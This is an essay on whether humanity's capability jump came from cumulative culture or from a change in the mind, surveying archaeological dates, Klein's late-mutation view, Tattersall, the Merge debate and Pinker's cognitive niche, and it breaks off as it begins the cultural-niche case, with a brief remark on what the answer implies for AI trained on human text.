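# Whether humanity's capability jump came from cumulative culture or from cognitive change

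## The question and the timeline of human evolution

Humans' nearest living relatives, the chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas of Africa, live in a narrow range of tropical habitats. Humans live on every continent and, according to *An Unstoppable Species?*, outnumber all other primates combined. Archaeologists, geneticists and psychologists have tried for well over a century to explain how human abilities came to differ so much from those of other apes, and most of their explanations emphasize either cumulative culture or cognitive change.

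One family of explanations attributes the jump to a change in the mind, in which hominins (the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees) evolved brains that could do something new, such as handle symbols or grammar. The other attributes it to cumulative culture, meaning socially learned knowledge that builds up over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. Simple culture is common. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* points out that many animals learn local habits from one another. A stone-tipped spear is an early example of the cumulative kind. Its maker has to shape a point, prepare a shaft and join the two with an adhesive, and *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* says the joining is extremely hard to learn just by watching. It probably took several generations to work out.

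Accumulation depends on the ratchet effect, which the psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues describe as later learners keeping an improvement so that the next one starts from it. Money is an example. In *Becoming Human*, the archaeologist Colin Renfrew (2006) traced it from stone cubes used as standard weights in the Indus Valley nearly 4,000 years ago, through the first coins, which appeared around the Aegean in the sixth century BC, to European banknotes more than two millennia later. The early coins were pieces of metal of a known weight, and the early banknotes stood for coins.

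The answer matters for forecasts about AI because language models first learn from a very large amount of mostly human-written text, in a stage called pretraining. If accumulated knowledge made humans powerful, the models may already have absorbed the source of that power, but if a cognitive change made humans powerful, AI may still have a comparable jump ahead.

### A dated timeline

The stone tool dates below come from the archaeologist Alastair Key's *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (2026). The date of the Neanderthal split is the genetic estimate in *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage*, and the dates from the dispersal onward are Renfrew's. The brain volumes for fossil and living hominins come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023). For comparison, a chimpanzee's brain averages 405 ml.

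| Years ago | Event | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 million | *Sahelanthropus*, the oldest proposed hominin, lives in Chad | 360–370 ml (one skull) |
| 3.3 million | First known stone tools, at Lomekwi in Kenya | 446 ml (*Australopithecus afarensis*, a possible maker) |
| About 2 million | *Homo erectus* appears; hand-axes follow by 1.75 million | 825 ml in Africa, 959 ml in Java and China |
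| 765,000–550,000 | Last common ancestor of living humans and Neanderthals | 1,227 ml (*Homo heidelbergensis*, present by 600,000) |
| 300,000–230,000 | Early *Homo sapiens* in Africa; the Middle Stone Age begins | 1,375 and 1,467 ml (two Moroccan skulls) |
| 60,000–50,000 | Main dispersal from Africa | 1,499 ml (*Homo sapiens* of the Upper Paleolithic) |
| About 11,000 | Settled villages in Western Asia, soon followed by farming | 1,330 ml (people today) |
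| A little under 6,000 | First cities in Mesopotamia, with writing soon after | 1,330 ml (people today) |

Several of these dates are less certain than they look in a table. The tool dates are minimum ages, because the oldest surviving site is unlikely to be the oldest that existed. Key estimates from the spacing of known sites that hominins began flaking stone about 3.9 million years ago, some 600,000 years before Lomekwi, and they may have used bone splinters or naturally sharp stones even earlier. Wood survives less well than stone, and the record of wooden spears starts only around 400,000 years ago, though Key thinks it reasonable to infer from the shoulder anatomy of *Homo erectus* that such spears are far older. Archaeologists use the term preservation bias for this distortion, which arises because some materials and periods survive better than others.

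The age of *Homo sapiens* depends on which fossils are counted as members of the species. *Early hominins from Morocco* treats the people of Jebel Irhoud, about 300,000 years old, as the earliest known members. Tattersall and colleagues exclude them and start with the Omo skull from Ethiopia, which is about 230,000 years old.

The Neanderthal split has also become less clear-cut. The geneticist David Reich (2026), in *Hypothesis*, proposes that Neanderthals formed only 400,000 to 250,000 years ago, when a population with a new way of preparing stone cores expanded into Europe and interbred with the people already there. Those earlier inhabitants would have contributed around 95 percent of the resulting ancestry. Reich presents this account as feasible, not established. If he is right, Neanderthals and modern humans shared some ancestors, and probably a toolmaking tradition, much more recently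 than the older date suggests.

The column of volumes shows a fourfold rise, which is why so many people look to the brain first. But changes in volume do not closely match changes in behavior. The first stone tools came with no visible growth in the brain. *Australopithecus garhi*, which lived 2.5 million years ago and may have butchered animals with stone flakes, had a brain of 450 ml, practically the same as that of its earlier relative *afarensis*. Neanderthals averaged 1,415 ml, within the range of modern people. Brains today are about 11 percent smaller than those of the Upper Paleolithic (the Eurasian period from about 50,000 to 12,000 years ago), although everything from farming to spaceflight came after the shrinkage began. These mismatches mean that nobody can find the jump by looking for the period when volume grew fastest, but they leave room for a change in the brain's organization,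 because volume does not reveal how a brain is wired.

### What "the jump" can mean

Writers on human origins have at least four different events in mind when they discuss humanity's capability jump, though they often write as if there were only one. An explanation that suits one event can fail badly for another.

The broadest version of the jump is the whole divergence from the other apes, which spans some seven million years and includes upright walking and a dexterous hand as well as changes in thinking. Almost any proposed cause could have operated over that much time. Comparing a living human with a living chimpanzee measures this total difference but cannot by itself show when any part of it arose.

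Some researchers place the jump in the Middle Pleistocene, roughly 750,000 to 125,000 years ago. Paige and Perreault (2024) estimate in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began* that stone tools became too complex for hominins to make without cumulative culture only after about 600,000 years ago. Tattersall and colleagues date the first throwing spears, hafted tools and built shelters to the same period, along with a marked increase in brain size. *Homo sapiens* did not yet exist when these changes began. If they were the jump, it cannot be explained by something unique to our species, and the ancestors of the Neanderthals were part of it.

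Others mean the spread of art and ornament after about 50,000 years ago. *Archaeology and the Origins of Modern Humans* (2002) describes how people in early Upper Paleolithic Europe pierced animal teeth and seashells, laboriously shaped beads and pendants from ivory and soft stone, and exchanged such objects over long distances. The archaeologist Richard Klein attributes this spread to a genetic mutation affecting the brain.

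What appeared then is usually called behavioral modernity, a disputed label for behaviors, such as art, ornaments and complex tools, that archaeologists take as signs of a modern mind. The best-known example is older and comes from Blombos Cave in South Africa, where around 70,000 years ago people pierced seashells for necklaces and cut a network of crossing lines into a lump of ochre. The label has drawn criticism since the 1990s, and the philosophers of science Meneganzin and Currie (2022) explain why in *Behavioural modernity, investigative disintegration & Rubicon expectation*. Archaeologists first drew up the list of modern traits from European sites, so European sites fit it best. Some of the traits, such as moving camp with the seasons, are also found in other species. And Neanderthal sites contain pigments, possible ornaments and burials, so a list strict enough to exclude all Neanderthals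 tends to exclude some undoubted *Homo sapiens* as well. Meneganzin and Currie would still keep the term, but as the name for a long, patchy process rather than a threshold that a population crosses.

The last event is the growth that followed farming, writing and, in the past three centuries, industry. It has affected the planet far more than the others. Renfrew stresses that it happened more than once. People in Western Asia, north and south China, Central America and West Africa took up farming with different crops, and cities arose in Mesopotamia and Mesoamerica without significant contact between them. A single mutation in one farming population could not explain that pattern.

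Much of the disagreement over human origins comes from confusing these events. One researcher may attribute ivory beads to a mutation while another attributes the cities of Mesopotamia to knowledge passed down through generations, and both can be right. They disagree when they explain the same event differently, or when one of them claims that an earlier event made all the later ones more or less inevitable.

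### The sapient paradox

Modern bodies came long before much of the behavior that people now think of as human. Renfrew named this gap the sapient paradox. In the abstract of the CARTA talk *Archaeological Evidence for Mind*, Renfrew asks why the phase of rapid construction that began with farming is only about 10,000 years old if the genetic basis of humankind was in place 200,000 years ago.

Renfrew doubts one easy answer to the puzzle, that humans kept evolving new mental abilities until just before farming began. The people who left Africa spread to Asia, Australia, Europe and eventually the Americas, and their descendants in all these places have the same full capacity for language. That is hard to explain unless the people who left already had it. Renfrew concludes that a child born today differs very little in innate capacity from one born 60,000 years ago, and that cities, writing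 and organized warfare must be products of culture.

Human genes have kept changing since then. Key mentions two changes that followed farming and herding. Some peoples evolved the ability to digest milk as adults, and in West Africa natural selection favored the sickle-cell variant, which protects against malaria, after farmers cleared forest and mosquitoes multiplied. Neither change helps explain writing. The argument from dispersal is therefore fairly strong for the last 60,000 years, but it does not apply to earlier periods, when most proponents of a cognitive change think it happened.

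Estimates of the gap's length differ because writers choose different start and end points. Meneganzin and Currie define it as the delay of more than 100,000 years between the first modern skeletons and the settled use of symbols, which they put after about 100,000 to 50,000 years ago. In the CARTA abstract, the gap ends with farming and lasts some 190,000 years. The psychologist Merlin Donald (2009), in *The sapient paradox*, also ends it with farming but starts it later, at 100,000 to 70,000 years ago, and gets a gap of "well over 50 000 years". Renfrew has also moved the start of the "tectonic phase", his term for the age of building and making, from the departure from Africa in the 2006 lecture to agriculture in the CARTA abstract.

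Donald gives two reasons to doubt that there is a paradox. First, the last Ice Age ruled out farming until about 12,000 years ago, and people domesticated plants and animals quickly once it ended. Second, the supposed delay includes the first boats, painting, sculpture and long-distance navigation. The second reason seems stronger. Climate cannot be the whole explanation, because *Homo sapiens* had already lived through a warm period about 125,000 years ago and left no sign of farming from it. Donald still accepts that change sped up dramatically around 10,000 years ago, and knows of no major change in the brain that could explain it.

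The paradox does not favor either side, although it is sometimes offered as an argument for one. We would expect a long delay if some invisible change in the brain came well after the modern skeleton, or if the brain was ready all along and knowledge accumulated very slowly.

### Tempo and cause

Most of this literature mixes the question of whether the change was sudden or gradual with the question of whether minds changed or culture accumulated. A sudden change need not point to a mutation, nor a gradual one to culture, because culture can change very fast, as the last few thousand years show, and natural selection usually works slowly.

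Researchers have proposed every combination. Meneganzin and Currie sort six models of modern behavior by tempo, place, date and cause. Their survey includes models for three of the four boxes below: Klein's mutation, the slow African build-up that Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued for in 2000, and the "cultural model" of Francesco d'Errico and Chris Stringer. Renfrew's view belongs in the fourth box.

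| | Minds changed | Culture accumulated |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | Klein: a mutation around 50,000 years ago produced the fully modern brain | Renfrew: people with essentially unchanged genes transformed their way of life within about 10,000 years |
| **Gradual** | McBrearty and Brooks: modern behavior built up in Africa from 300,000–250,000 years ago, as a result of the evolution of *Homo sapiens* | d'Errico and Stringer: several hominin species already had the capacity, and innovations came, vanished and returned until societies could hold on to them |

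Some of these placements are rough. McBrearty and Brooks's account counts as biological because it ties modern behavior to the origin of the species, but it needs no special genetic change to explain the later expansion from Africa, so it could be placed somewhat further to the right. Tattersall (2008), in *An Evolutionary Framework for the Acquisition of Symbolic Cognition by Homo sapiens*, rejects "slow fine-tuning over the eons" and so belongs in the top row. A later account by Tattersall and colleagues straddles the columns, because it holds that a biological change made the brain ready for language when *Homo sapiens* first evolved, but that this capacity went unused for language until somebody invented it around 100,000 years ago.

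Researchers disagree even about whether hominin brains grew gradually or in steps. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analyzed 285 fossil skulls, running their models on a thousand versions of the family tree to account for uncertainty about ancestry. They found that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in the more recent ones. Tattersall and colleagues instead see long periods of little change, with most increases coming when new species appeared. They think that paleoanthropologists lump too many fossils into too few species, which would make stepwise increases look gradual. The statistical study is more systematic, and it tested alternative ways of classifying the fossils, but it cannot correct for species that nobody has yet recognized.

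The biological and cultural changes in this timeline are hard to separate. Püschel and colleagues note that a feedback between brains and culture would produce accelerating growth, and Key thinks such feedback, known as gene-culture coevolution, has occurred throughout the history of hominin toolmaking. One of Key's examples is a small bony projection at the base of the middle finger, which braces the hand against the forces of toolmaking. The oldest known specimen is 1.42 million years old, and hand-axes are more than 300,000 years older. The projection may have evolved because hominins were already making heavy tools, or it may have evolved earlier, in hominins whose hand bones have not been found, and made the tools possible.

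## The case that minds changed

Researchers who attribute the jump to a change in the mind disagree about what changed and when. Some think that language or symbolic thought appeared late and quickly, either as *Homo sapiens* evolved or long afterwards. Others think that reasoning, language and cooperation evolved together over millions of years, and that culture is largely their product. Support for the late view comes mainly from archaeology, while the gradual view is based mainly on psychology and the logic of natural selection.

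### Klein's late change in the brain

Klein gave the best-known account of a late cognitive change. In *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins* (1995), he pointed out that people living in Africa between 100,000 and 60,000 years ago looked modern, or nearly so, but behaved much like Neanderthals. They flaked stone skilfully, made fire at will, hunted large mammals and sometimes buried their dead. But they made few types of tool, which hardly varied from one region or millennium to the next. They did not fish, rarely shaped bone into standard tools and left no art that Klein considered indisputable. He concluded that they were "cognitively human, but not cognitively modern".

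Klein dated the change to between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. People began to make ornaments and bone needles, to fish, to build elaborate hearths and to carry good stone over hundreds of kilometers. They also moved into the coldest parts of Eurasia. As of 1995, the oldest securely dated ornaments were ostrich-eggshell beads from Enkapune ya Muto in Kenya. The beads were about 46,000 years old, several thousand years older than similar finds in Europe, which suggested to Klein that the change began in Africa.

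Klein attributes the jump to a change in how the brain was organized. The brain had reached roughly its present size more than 150,000 years ago, so growth could not be the cause. He suspected that the new wiring allowed rapid speech, in which people combine a small set of distinct sounds into any number of words and sentences. In Stanford Magazine's *Suddenly Smarter* (2002), Klein says such language also lets people work through complicated situations in their heads.

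In that profile Klein still attributes the change to one lucky mutation, which spread because it arose in a small population and gave its carriers a large advantage. His later paper, *Population structure and the evolution of Homo sapiens in Africa* (Klein 2019), instead proposes that climate changes repeatedly broke up and remixed African populations, and that one of these mixtures brought together several genes whose combined effect improved thinking or communication. This version no longer needs a single mutation with an enormous effect, but it keeps the date and still treats the African Later Stone Age and the Eurasian Upper Paleolithic as results of a biological change.

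### Why Klein preferred a neural cause

Most of the archaeologists who agreed with Klein that behavior changed suddenly preferred a social explanation, such as population growth or competition between groups. Klein thought such explanations "more circular" than his own, because they still have to explain why society changed at that moment after such a long time without change. A mutation needs no such explanation, because mutations happen by chance. Klein also argued against population growth in particular, because a long drought between about 60,000 and 30,000 years ago seems to have shrunk the population in most of Africa.

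The objection about the drought is good if the evidence for shrinking populations holds up. The charge of circularity is weaker. Chance can explain a mutation at any date, so a theorist can place one wherever the archaeological record changes. Until somebody finds independent evidence of the mutation, the only reason to believe in it is the artifacts it is supposed to explain.

Klein acknowledged to Stanford Magazine that his idea could not be tested at the time, since fossils preserve neither the brain's wiring nor the beginning of speech. His date is easier to test. He said that large numbers of "modern" artifacts much older than 45,000 years would count against him, as would signs of a sudden population shift that could have changed behavior. He also hoped that geneticists would identify and date the genes behind modern language. In 2002, Stanford Magazine's *RED ALL OVER* reported that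 a study of a language-related gene supported him. But as American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* recounts, geneticists later found the human variant of that gene, FOXP2, in Neanderthal DNA, so it cannot mark a change that happened only in modern humans 50,000 years ago.

Perhaps the most serious challenge to the date, by Klein's own account, came from Katanda, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and was already known in 1995. Excavators there had found carefully made barbed bone points and signs of fishing in deposits dated to between 155,000 and 90,000 years ago. Klein accepted that if those dates were right, modern behavior and modern anatomy might have appeared together. By 2002 he doubted the dates, because the points were less worn than the animal bones around them and might have slipped down from a younger layer. He dismissed other early finds as isolated, "perhaps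 the work of an occasional premodern Leonardo". He held that early examples should be fairly numerous, highly patterned and from well-documented deposits.

That standard sensibly guards against misdated objects and natural scratches that look like art. It also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because small populations would have left few ornaments whatever their brains were like, and Klein himself describes the African record as skimpy.

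Some Neanderthals in France also puzzled Klein. The makers of the Châtelperronian, a toolmaking culture that lasted one or two thousand years sometime between 42,000 and 36,000 years ago, shaped bone tools, wore pendants and probably built huts. The only human remains found with these objects look Neanderthal. The makers may have copied the modern humans then entering Europe. But if Neanderthals could copy modern behavior, their brains were capable of it, and Klein had no good explanation for why they did not adopt it more widely.

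### Tattersall's dormant capacity

Ian Tattersall dates the change in the brain much earlier than Klein does, to the origin of *Homo sapiens*, and argues that language released its potential. He seeks to explain symbolic thought, by which he means the habit of breaking the world into mental symbols and rearranging them to imagine how things might be otherwise. Apes can learn symbols and can follow a string such as "take, red, ball, outside", but Tattersall (2016) argues in *The Thinking Primate* that they only add one symbol to the next and do not rearrange them to produce alternatives. He considers this a difference of kind between apes and humans.

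Tattersall's proposal links this ability to a new anatomy that appeared around 200,000 years ago, with a skull, chest and pelvis that differed from those of earlier hominins. He thinks a fairly small genetic change, probably in how genes are regulated, had effects throughout the developing body, and he sees no reason why those effects should have stopped at the bones. The brain could have acquired new connections at the same time. The new potential then went unused until people invented language about 100,000 years ago. Tattersall compares this to the ancestors of birds, which had feathers for millions of years before any of them flew. Biologists call reusing an existing trait in this way exaptation.

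This account explains why modern bodies came so long before ornaments. It also explains how the new behavior could have spread quickly, since people whose brains were ready for language could learn it from their neighbors. But the evidence for the biological half is thin. No fossil shows that the brain was rewired when the skeleton changed, and Tattersall chose that moment because he sees no other obvious occasion for it. Project Syndicate's *did humans invent modernity* raises the natural objection that if biology gave the first *Homo sapiens* dramatic advantages, their sites in Africa between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago ought to show it. Tattersall can reply that nobody had yet discovered what the new brain could do, which is possible but makes the biological change very hard to check.

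Tattersall may not belong wholly among those who credit cognitive change. In his account, the brain made the transformation of human life 100,000 years ago possible, but culture triggered it, through an invention that people learned from one another.

### The syntax-first account

Tattersall has also worked with linguists on a more exact proposal about what appeared. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (2014), which he wrote with Johan Bolhuis, Noam Chomsky and Robert Berwick, defines language as a system for computation in the brain. On this definition, speech and signing are two ways of expressing language, and communication is one of its uses rather than its essence.

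The system's central operation, Merge, takes exactly two items and forms a set from them. Merging *the* and *apples* gives {the, apples}. Merge can also apply to its own results, so adding *ate* gives {ate, {the, apples}}, and the process can continue without limit. Merge also accounts for how a word can be pronounced in one position but interpreted in another as well. In "Guess what boys eat", *what* comes before *boys*, but it also stands for the thing eaten, which would normally follow the verb. Merging {boys, {eat, what}} with the *what* already inside it gives {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}, and speakers pronounce only the first *what*.

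Bolhuis and colleagues argue that a language faculty this simple could have appeared in a single rapid event. They date the event by the oldest symbolic objects, which they say are about 100,000 years old. They point out that a child born in England and raised in northern Alaska would readily learn the local language, and vice versa, so the language faculty seems not to have changed since living populations separated.

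Researchers have disagreed sharply over whether a simple operation implies a simple origin. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, objected that even if nobody could have half of Merge, it does not follow that one mutation produced it. They suggested that a restricted form might have come first, which let people merge only two separate items, and that a second form then let them merge an item with one of its own parts. Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, replied that each restricted form is ordinary set formation plus an extra condition, which makes the supposed forerunners more complicated than Merge itself.

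That reply is fair as far as the definitions go. But Berwick and Chomsky also agree that an operation's formal complexity does not determine how many evolutionary steps it took, and that many steps must have come before Merge. Merge's simplicity therefore makes a sudden origin easier to believe, but it is not evidence that one occurred. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* examines the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which one mutation was the whole biological basis of Merge, and concludes that evolutionary dynamics give no reason to adopt it.

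Living people everywhere have much the same capacity for language, which suggests that it evolved before their populations separated or has spread to all of them since. This does not show that the capacity is recent. A much older one could be just as uniform if people who lacked it left few descendants, which is also why nearly everyone has two working eyes.

In *Language Did Not Spring Forth 100,000 Years Ago*, Philip Lieberman (2015) rejects the whole approach, arguing that language evolved gradually over millions of years, that its main role is communication, and that speech is its normal form. Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues (2015), in *Language*, answered that he was talking about something else, since by language they mean a system for building hierarchical structures. Much of this dispute is about the definition. If language includes hearing, vocal control and words as well as syntax,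 large parts of it are certainly old, as Bolhuis and colleagues acknowledge when they suggest that mammals in general may be able to hear the difference between *b* and *p*.

The definition also separates people who appear to be on the same side. Klein's best guess is that the late change was fast, articulate speech, which Bolhuis and colleagues explicitly exclude from language proper. The 2014 paper describes the appearance of language as the "cultural stimulus" that released an existing potential, but it also describes Merge as an evolutionary innovation, which a culture could not simply have invented. This leaves unclear whether the decisive event of 100,000 years ago was genetic or cultural.

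### Working memory

In 2005, Frederick Coolidge and Thomas Wynn suggested a less dramatic change, a mutation that affected either working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) or the brain's short-term store for speech sounds. Tattersall mentions their idea as one possibility among several. *Cognitive Archeology and the Attentional System* describes the standard psychological model of working memory, in which a control system coordinates one temporary store for images and another for sounds, and directs both toward a goal.

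A better working memory would help with many things at once. A toolmaker could keep more steps in mind, a hunter could compare several plans, and a speaker could remember the start of a long sentence until its end. Better control would also help people resist impulses, such as eating food they could store. According to the review, most of the behavior found only in modern humans puts heavy demands on working memory. The proposal is attractive because it explains why such different skills might have improved together, and it lets archaeologists look for evidence in traps and complex tools as well as in beads.

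The working memory proposal identifies what might have changed, but the date has to come from the archaeological record. Working memory comes in degrees, and other primates have it too, so a series of small improvements over half a million years would fit the proposal as well as a mutation 50,000 years ago.

### From artifacts to minds

All the late accounts therefore depend on inferring what people's minds were like from the objects they made. Tattersall has stated this inference more openly than most.

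The case begins with the claim that symbolic objects show symbolic thought. Tattersall and his co-authors leave out nearly all stone tools, because tools have practical uses and people can learn even very complicated techniques by imitation. That leaves objects whose only apparent use was to convey meaning. Tattersall admits that opinions differ about many of them, such as a 250,000-year-old lump of stone from Israel that looks vaguely like a woman. He is more confident about two engraved pieces of ochre from Blombos Cave, because they differ slightly in age but carry much the same design, which suggests a shared convention. Inferring symbolic thought from the best examples seems reasonably safe.

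Tattersall makes an exception for one technology. About 72,000 years ago, people at Pinnacle Point in South Africa heated a stone called silcrete in several stages to make it easier to flake, and he thinks only symbolic minds could have managed it. But if one elaborate procedure can reveal symbolic thought, he can't rule out all the others merely because people can imitate such procedures.

The argument depends more on the claim that people who left no symbols did not think symbolically. Tattersall grants that any particular group might leave no trace of its symbols, but he expects a symbolic species to leave consistent signs across its range and history. He finds no such signs among the Neanderthals, whose remains archaeologists have studied exhaustively. The exceptions include a shell from Java that somebody scratched half a million years ago and eagle talons from Croatia that Neanderthals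 may have worn 130,000 years ago. He sets them aside because they do not belong to any lasting tradition.

The case is weakest where it treats a lack of symbols as evidence that the capacity for symbolic thought was missing. Symbols in wood, skin or song would rarely survive, and Tattersall's own theory creates a bigger difficulty. He believes that *Homo sapiens* had this capacity for about 100,000 years without using it. If so, a lack of symbols cannot show a lack of capacity, and Neanderthals may also have had the capacity and never used it. A book review in American Scientist makes a related point about language, and calls the mistake of expecting immediate effects the "Fallacy of Instant Consequences". Language allows creativity but does not guarantee it, and very creative people are rare, so a small population might have talked for a long time before producing anything that archaeologists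 would notice.

The reasoning ends with the claim that a wide and lasting change in behavior needs a biological cause. This is false as a general rule, and Klein does not believe it, since he attributes the changes of the last 45,000 years, including farming, mainly to culture. His reason for treating the earlier change differently is that bodies and behavior had changed slowly and together until about 50,000 years ago, after which bodies stayed much the same and behavior changed faster and faster. A new ability to innovate would explain the break, because people could then adapt by inventing things instead of evolving.

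But the earlier pattern is doubtful. One of Klein's main examples was that the first stone tools, which in 1995 seemed to be about 2.5 million years old, appeared at about the same time as the first larger-brained members of *Homo*. The tools since found at Lomekwi are much older, so the two events no longer coincide. Tattersall, using much of the same record, sees almost the opposite pattern, with new kinds of tool usually appearing well after new kinds of hominin. Early members of *Homo*, for example, kept making their predecessors' simple flakes for a long time before anyone made a hand-axe. If bodies and behavior were never closely linked, their separation 50,000 years ago is not unusual and does not need a mutation to explain it.

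Even a genetic change of the right age might not settle the matter. *Culture, genes, and the human revolution* challenges the common assumption that modern behavior required a prior mutation, and raises the possibility that cultural innovation led to changes in the genome. The spread of milk digestion among herding peoples shows that a cultural change can come first and lead to a genetic one.

### Populations that had already separated

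Geography is another problem for the idea of a late mutation. Unlike a technique, which people can learn from strangers, an inherited change in the brain passes only from parent to child. A mutation that arose in East Africa could not affect people in southern Africa or Australia until carriers moved there and had children.

Many such separate populations existed by 50,000 years ago. Genetic models date divisions among living African peoples to more than 70,000 years ago. According to Nikos-Rose's report for the University of California, Davis, one such modeling study concluded that no single African population gave rise to all living humans. Yet all living humans have the full capacity for language, so a late mutation would have had to spread across these divisions.

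Tattersall argues against Klein that for a late mutation to become universal, people who had it would have had to replace people who lacked it throughout the Old World in a very short time, although the two groups had identical skeletons. Complete replacement may not have been necessary. If newcomers and residents had children together, natural selection could have spread a very useful gene among the residents' descendants. But that takes many generations and steady contact, and in Klein's revised version several genes have to spread this way.

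The dates Klein had in 1995 were consistent with a spread from Africa into Europe, with modern behavior appearing in Kenya 46,000 years ago, in southeastern Europe about 43,000 years ago and in western Europe two or three thousand years later. Migrants carrying either a new gene or new inventions would produce that pattern. Australia did not fit the sequence even then. Some dates suggested that people had arrived there by 60,000 years ago, after crossing at least 80 kilometers of open sea, and Klein conceded that it would be hard to deny that anyone who could build boats for such a voyage had an essentially modern mind.

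If similar behavior developed in places with no contact between them, one regional mutation cannot explain it. The people there must already have shared the necessary capacity, and something else must have led them to use it. Tattersall's version fits such a pattern better because it places the capacity before the populations separated. The problem partly remains, though, because an invention also needs contact to spread, and groups that were isolated when language appeared would have had to invent it themselves.

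### The cognitive niche

The gradual view avoids these difficulties because it involves no single event that needs a date. John Tooby and the anthropologist Irven DeVore proposed it in 1987, and the psychologist Steven Pinker has done the most to develop it. In *The cognitive niche*, Pinker takes up a question asked by Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin. Wallace could not see why hunter-gatherers should have evolved brains good enough for mathematics and law, and decided that a higher intelligence must have intervened. Pinker answers that hunter-gatherers needed powerful minds to get their food.

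Almost everything an animal eats, apart from fruit, is part of another organism that would be better off keeping it. Plants therefore evolve poisons, and animals evolve speed, armor and camouflage. Their enemies evolve livers that break down the poison or sharper teeth, and each side keeps adapting to the other over many generations. Humans broke out of this contest by occupying what Tooby and DeVore called the cognitive niche, a way of life based on causal reasoning, language and cooperation, which lets them outwit other species within a lifetime.

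Humans can change their methods faster than animals and plants can evolve defenses. When hunters invent a new trap, deer can evolve a defense only if some of them already carry a genetic variant that makes them less likely to be caught. Those deer must then survive and breed more than the rest for many generations before the variant becomes common. A hunter whose trap fails can work out why, try a different one the next day, and tell others what worked. By the time the deer had evolved a defense against the first trap, the hunters would be using another. Plants are in a worse position, because a poison that took thousands of years to evolve may be useless against someone who thinks of soaking or cooking the root. Animals can learn to avoid hunters, which makes the contest less one-sided, but physical defenses such as thicker armor still have to evolve.

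Pinker illustrates the idea with the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's description of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. A cloud of insects at the entrance shows that a burrow is in use. The hunters light crusts from old termite nests there, because these burn slowly and give off thick smoke. They watch where the smoke comes out to find the other exits, and block them. Then they listen at the ground for movement and dig. Once, after several holes had missed, a man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while his companions listened above ground for the noise. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo at once.

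Three abilities made this hunt possible, and Pinker argues that each makes the others more valuable. Language makes knowledge more useful by letting people pass it on, and knowledge gives them something worth saying. Knowledge also lets people cooperate with little sacrifice, because a person who teaches a neighbor to fish still knows how to fish. Combining words greatly expands what people can share. If a speaker has about ten choices at each position, there are some 10²⁰ possible sentences of twenty words. Pinker therefore expects all three abilities to have evolved together in small steps, starting in hominins that already walked upright, had dexterous hands, ate some meat and lived in groups.

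He also proposes how minds that evolved for hunting came to do science. People often describe abstract matters in the language of space and force. They say that an inheritance "went to Fred" just as a messenger "went to Istanbul". If the mind can reuse its reasoning about moving objects for possession, time or numbers, it does not need a separate evolved ability for each science. Much of modern thought would then be an old ability applied to new subjects, and would not require a late mutation.

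In an extract from his 1997 book *How the Mind Works*, reproduced in the University of Rochester's *A Cognitive Scientist's Perspective on Knowledge and Reasoning*, Pinker says that cultures differ because they pool expertise from different times and places. He accepts that people build on earlier discoveries. But in the later paper he sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining how the mind evolved, or to give gene-culture coevolution one, except in the obvious sense that what people do alters the conditions under which they evolve.

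The argument about speed supports that ranking less well than it might seem to. It shows that learned tactics can outpace the defenses other species evolve, but not that individuals work those tactics out by reasoning. If people took ten generations of trial and error to perfect a way of removing poison from a root, that would still be far too fast for the plant to evolve a new defense. As Pinker says, the armadillo hunters had inherited some of what they knew and made up the rest on the spot. The knotted vine looks like real causal reasoning, but the use of termite nests may be a tradition that no living hunter could have devised alone. Experiments on how well people understand their own tools are a better guide to the balance between reasoning and tradition than anecdotes like this one.

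Pinker also cites evidence that hunters take many years to become skilled. In the foraging societies that the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan studied, men ate more than they produced until age 18, and their output did not peak until 32. Pinker concludes that hunting depends on knowledge and that a long childhood is an apprenticeship. The figures are equally good evidence that intelligence is not much use without many years of learning, partly from other people.

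Pinker's theory also has a problem with dates, though not the same one as Klein's. Pinker expects the three abilities to have grown slowly before "exploding in behaviorally modern *H. sapiens*", but his theory doesn't explain why the explosion came when it did. It would still hold if modern behavior turned out to be twice as old as archaeologists had thought, or much younger.

Pinker proposes a stricter test, based on the genome. If he is right, natural selection should have favored many genes that mainly affect intelligence, language or social behavior, and not just the overall size of the brain. Finding them would count against the idea that a single mutation caused the jump, and against the idea that culture alone caused it while the brain hardly changed. It would not rule out gene-culture coevolution, because natural selection would favor the same kinds of genes in a society that already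 depended on learned skills.

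## The case that accumulated culture made the difference

Pinker accepts that his armadillo hunters had inherited part of what they knew. Some researchers who study cultural evolution think this inherited knowledge matters far more than the hunters' reasoning. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) grant that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning, but argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one of the habitats humans occupy. Henrich developed the argument in a popular book, *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), where he credits human technology to many minds working over generations rather than to inventive individuals.

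Boyd and colleagues disagree with Pinker partly about how well people understand the tools and customs they rely on. If Pinker is right, somebody figured out why a tool or custom works and then explained it to others. Boyd and colleagues expect that people often depend on practices that none of them fully understands.

### Dressing for an Arctic winter

Boyd and colleagues ask readers to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic. Winter temperatures there average between −25 and −35 °C. A cloak would be enough for someone who could sit still in shelter, but a hunter has to move about in the wind.

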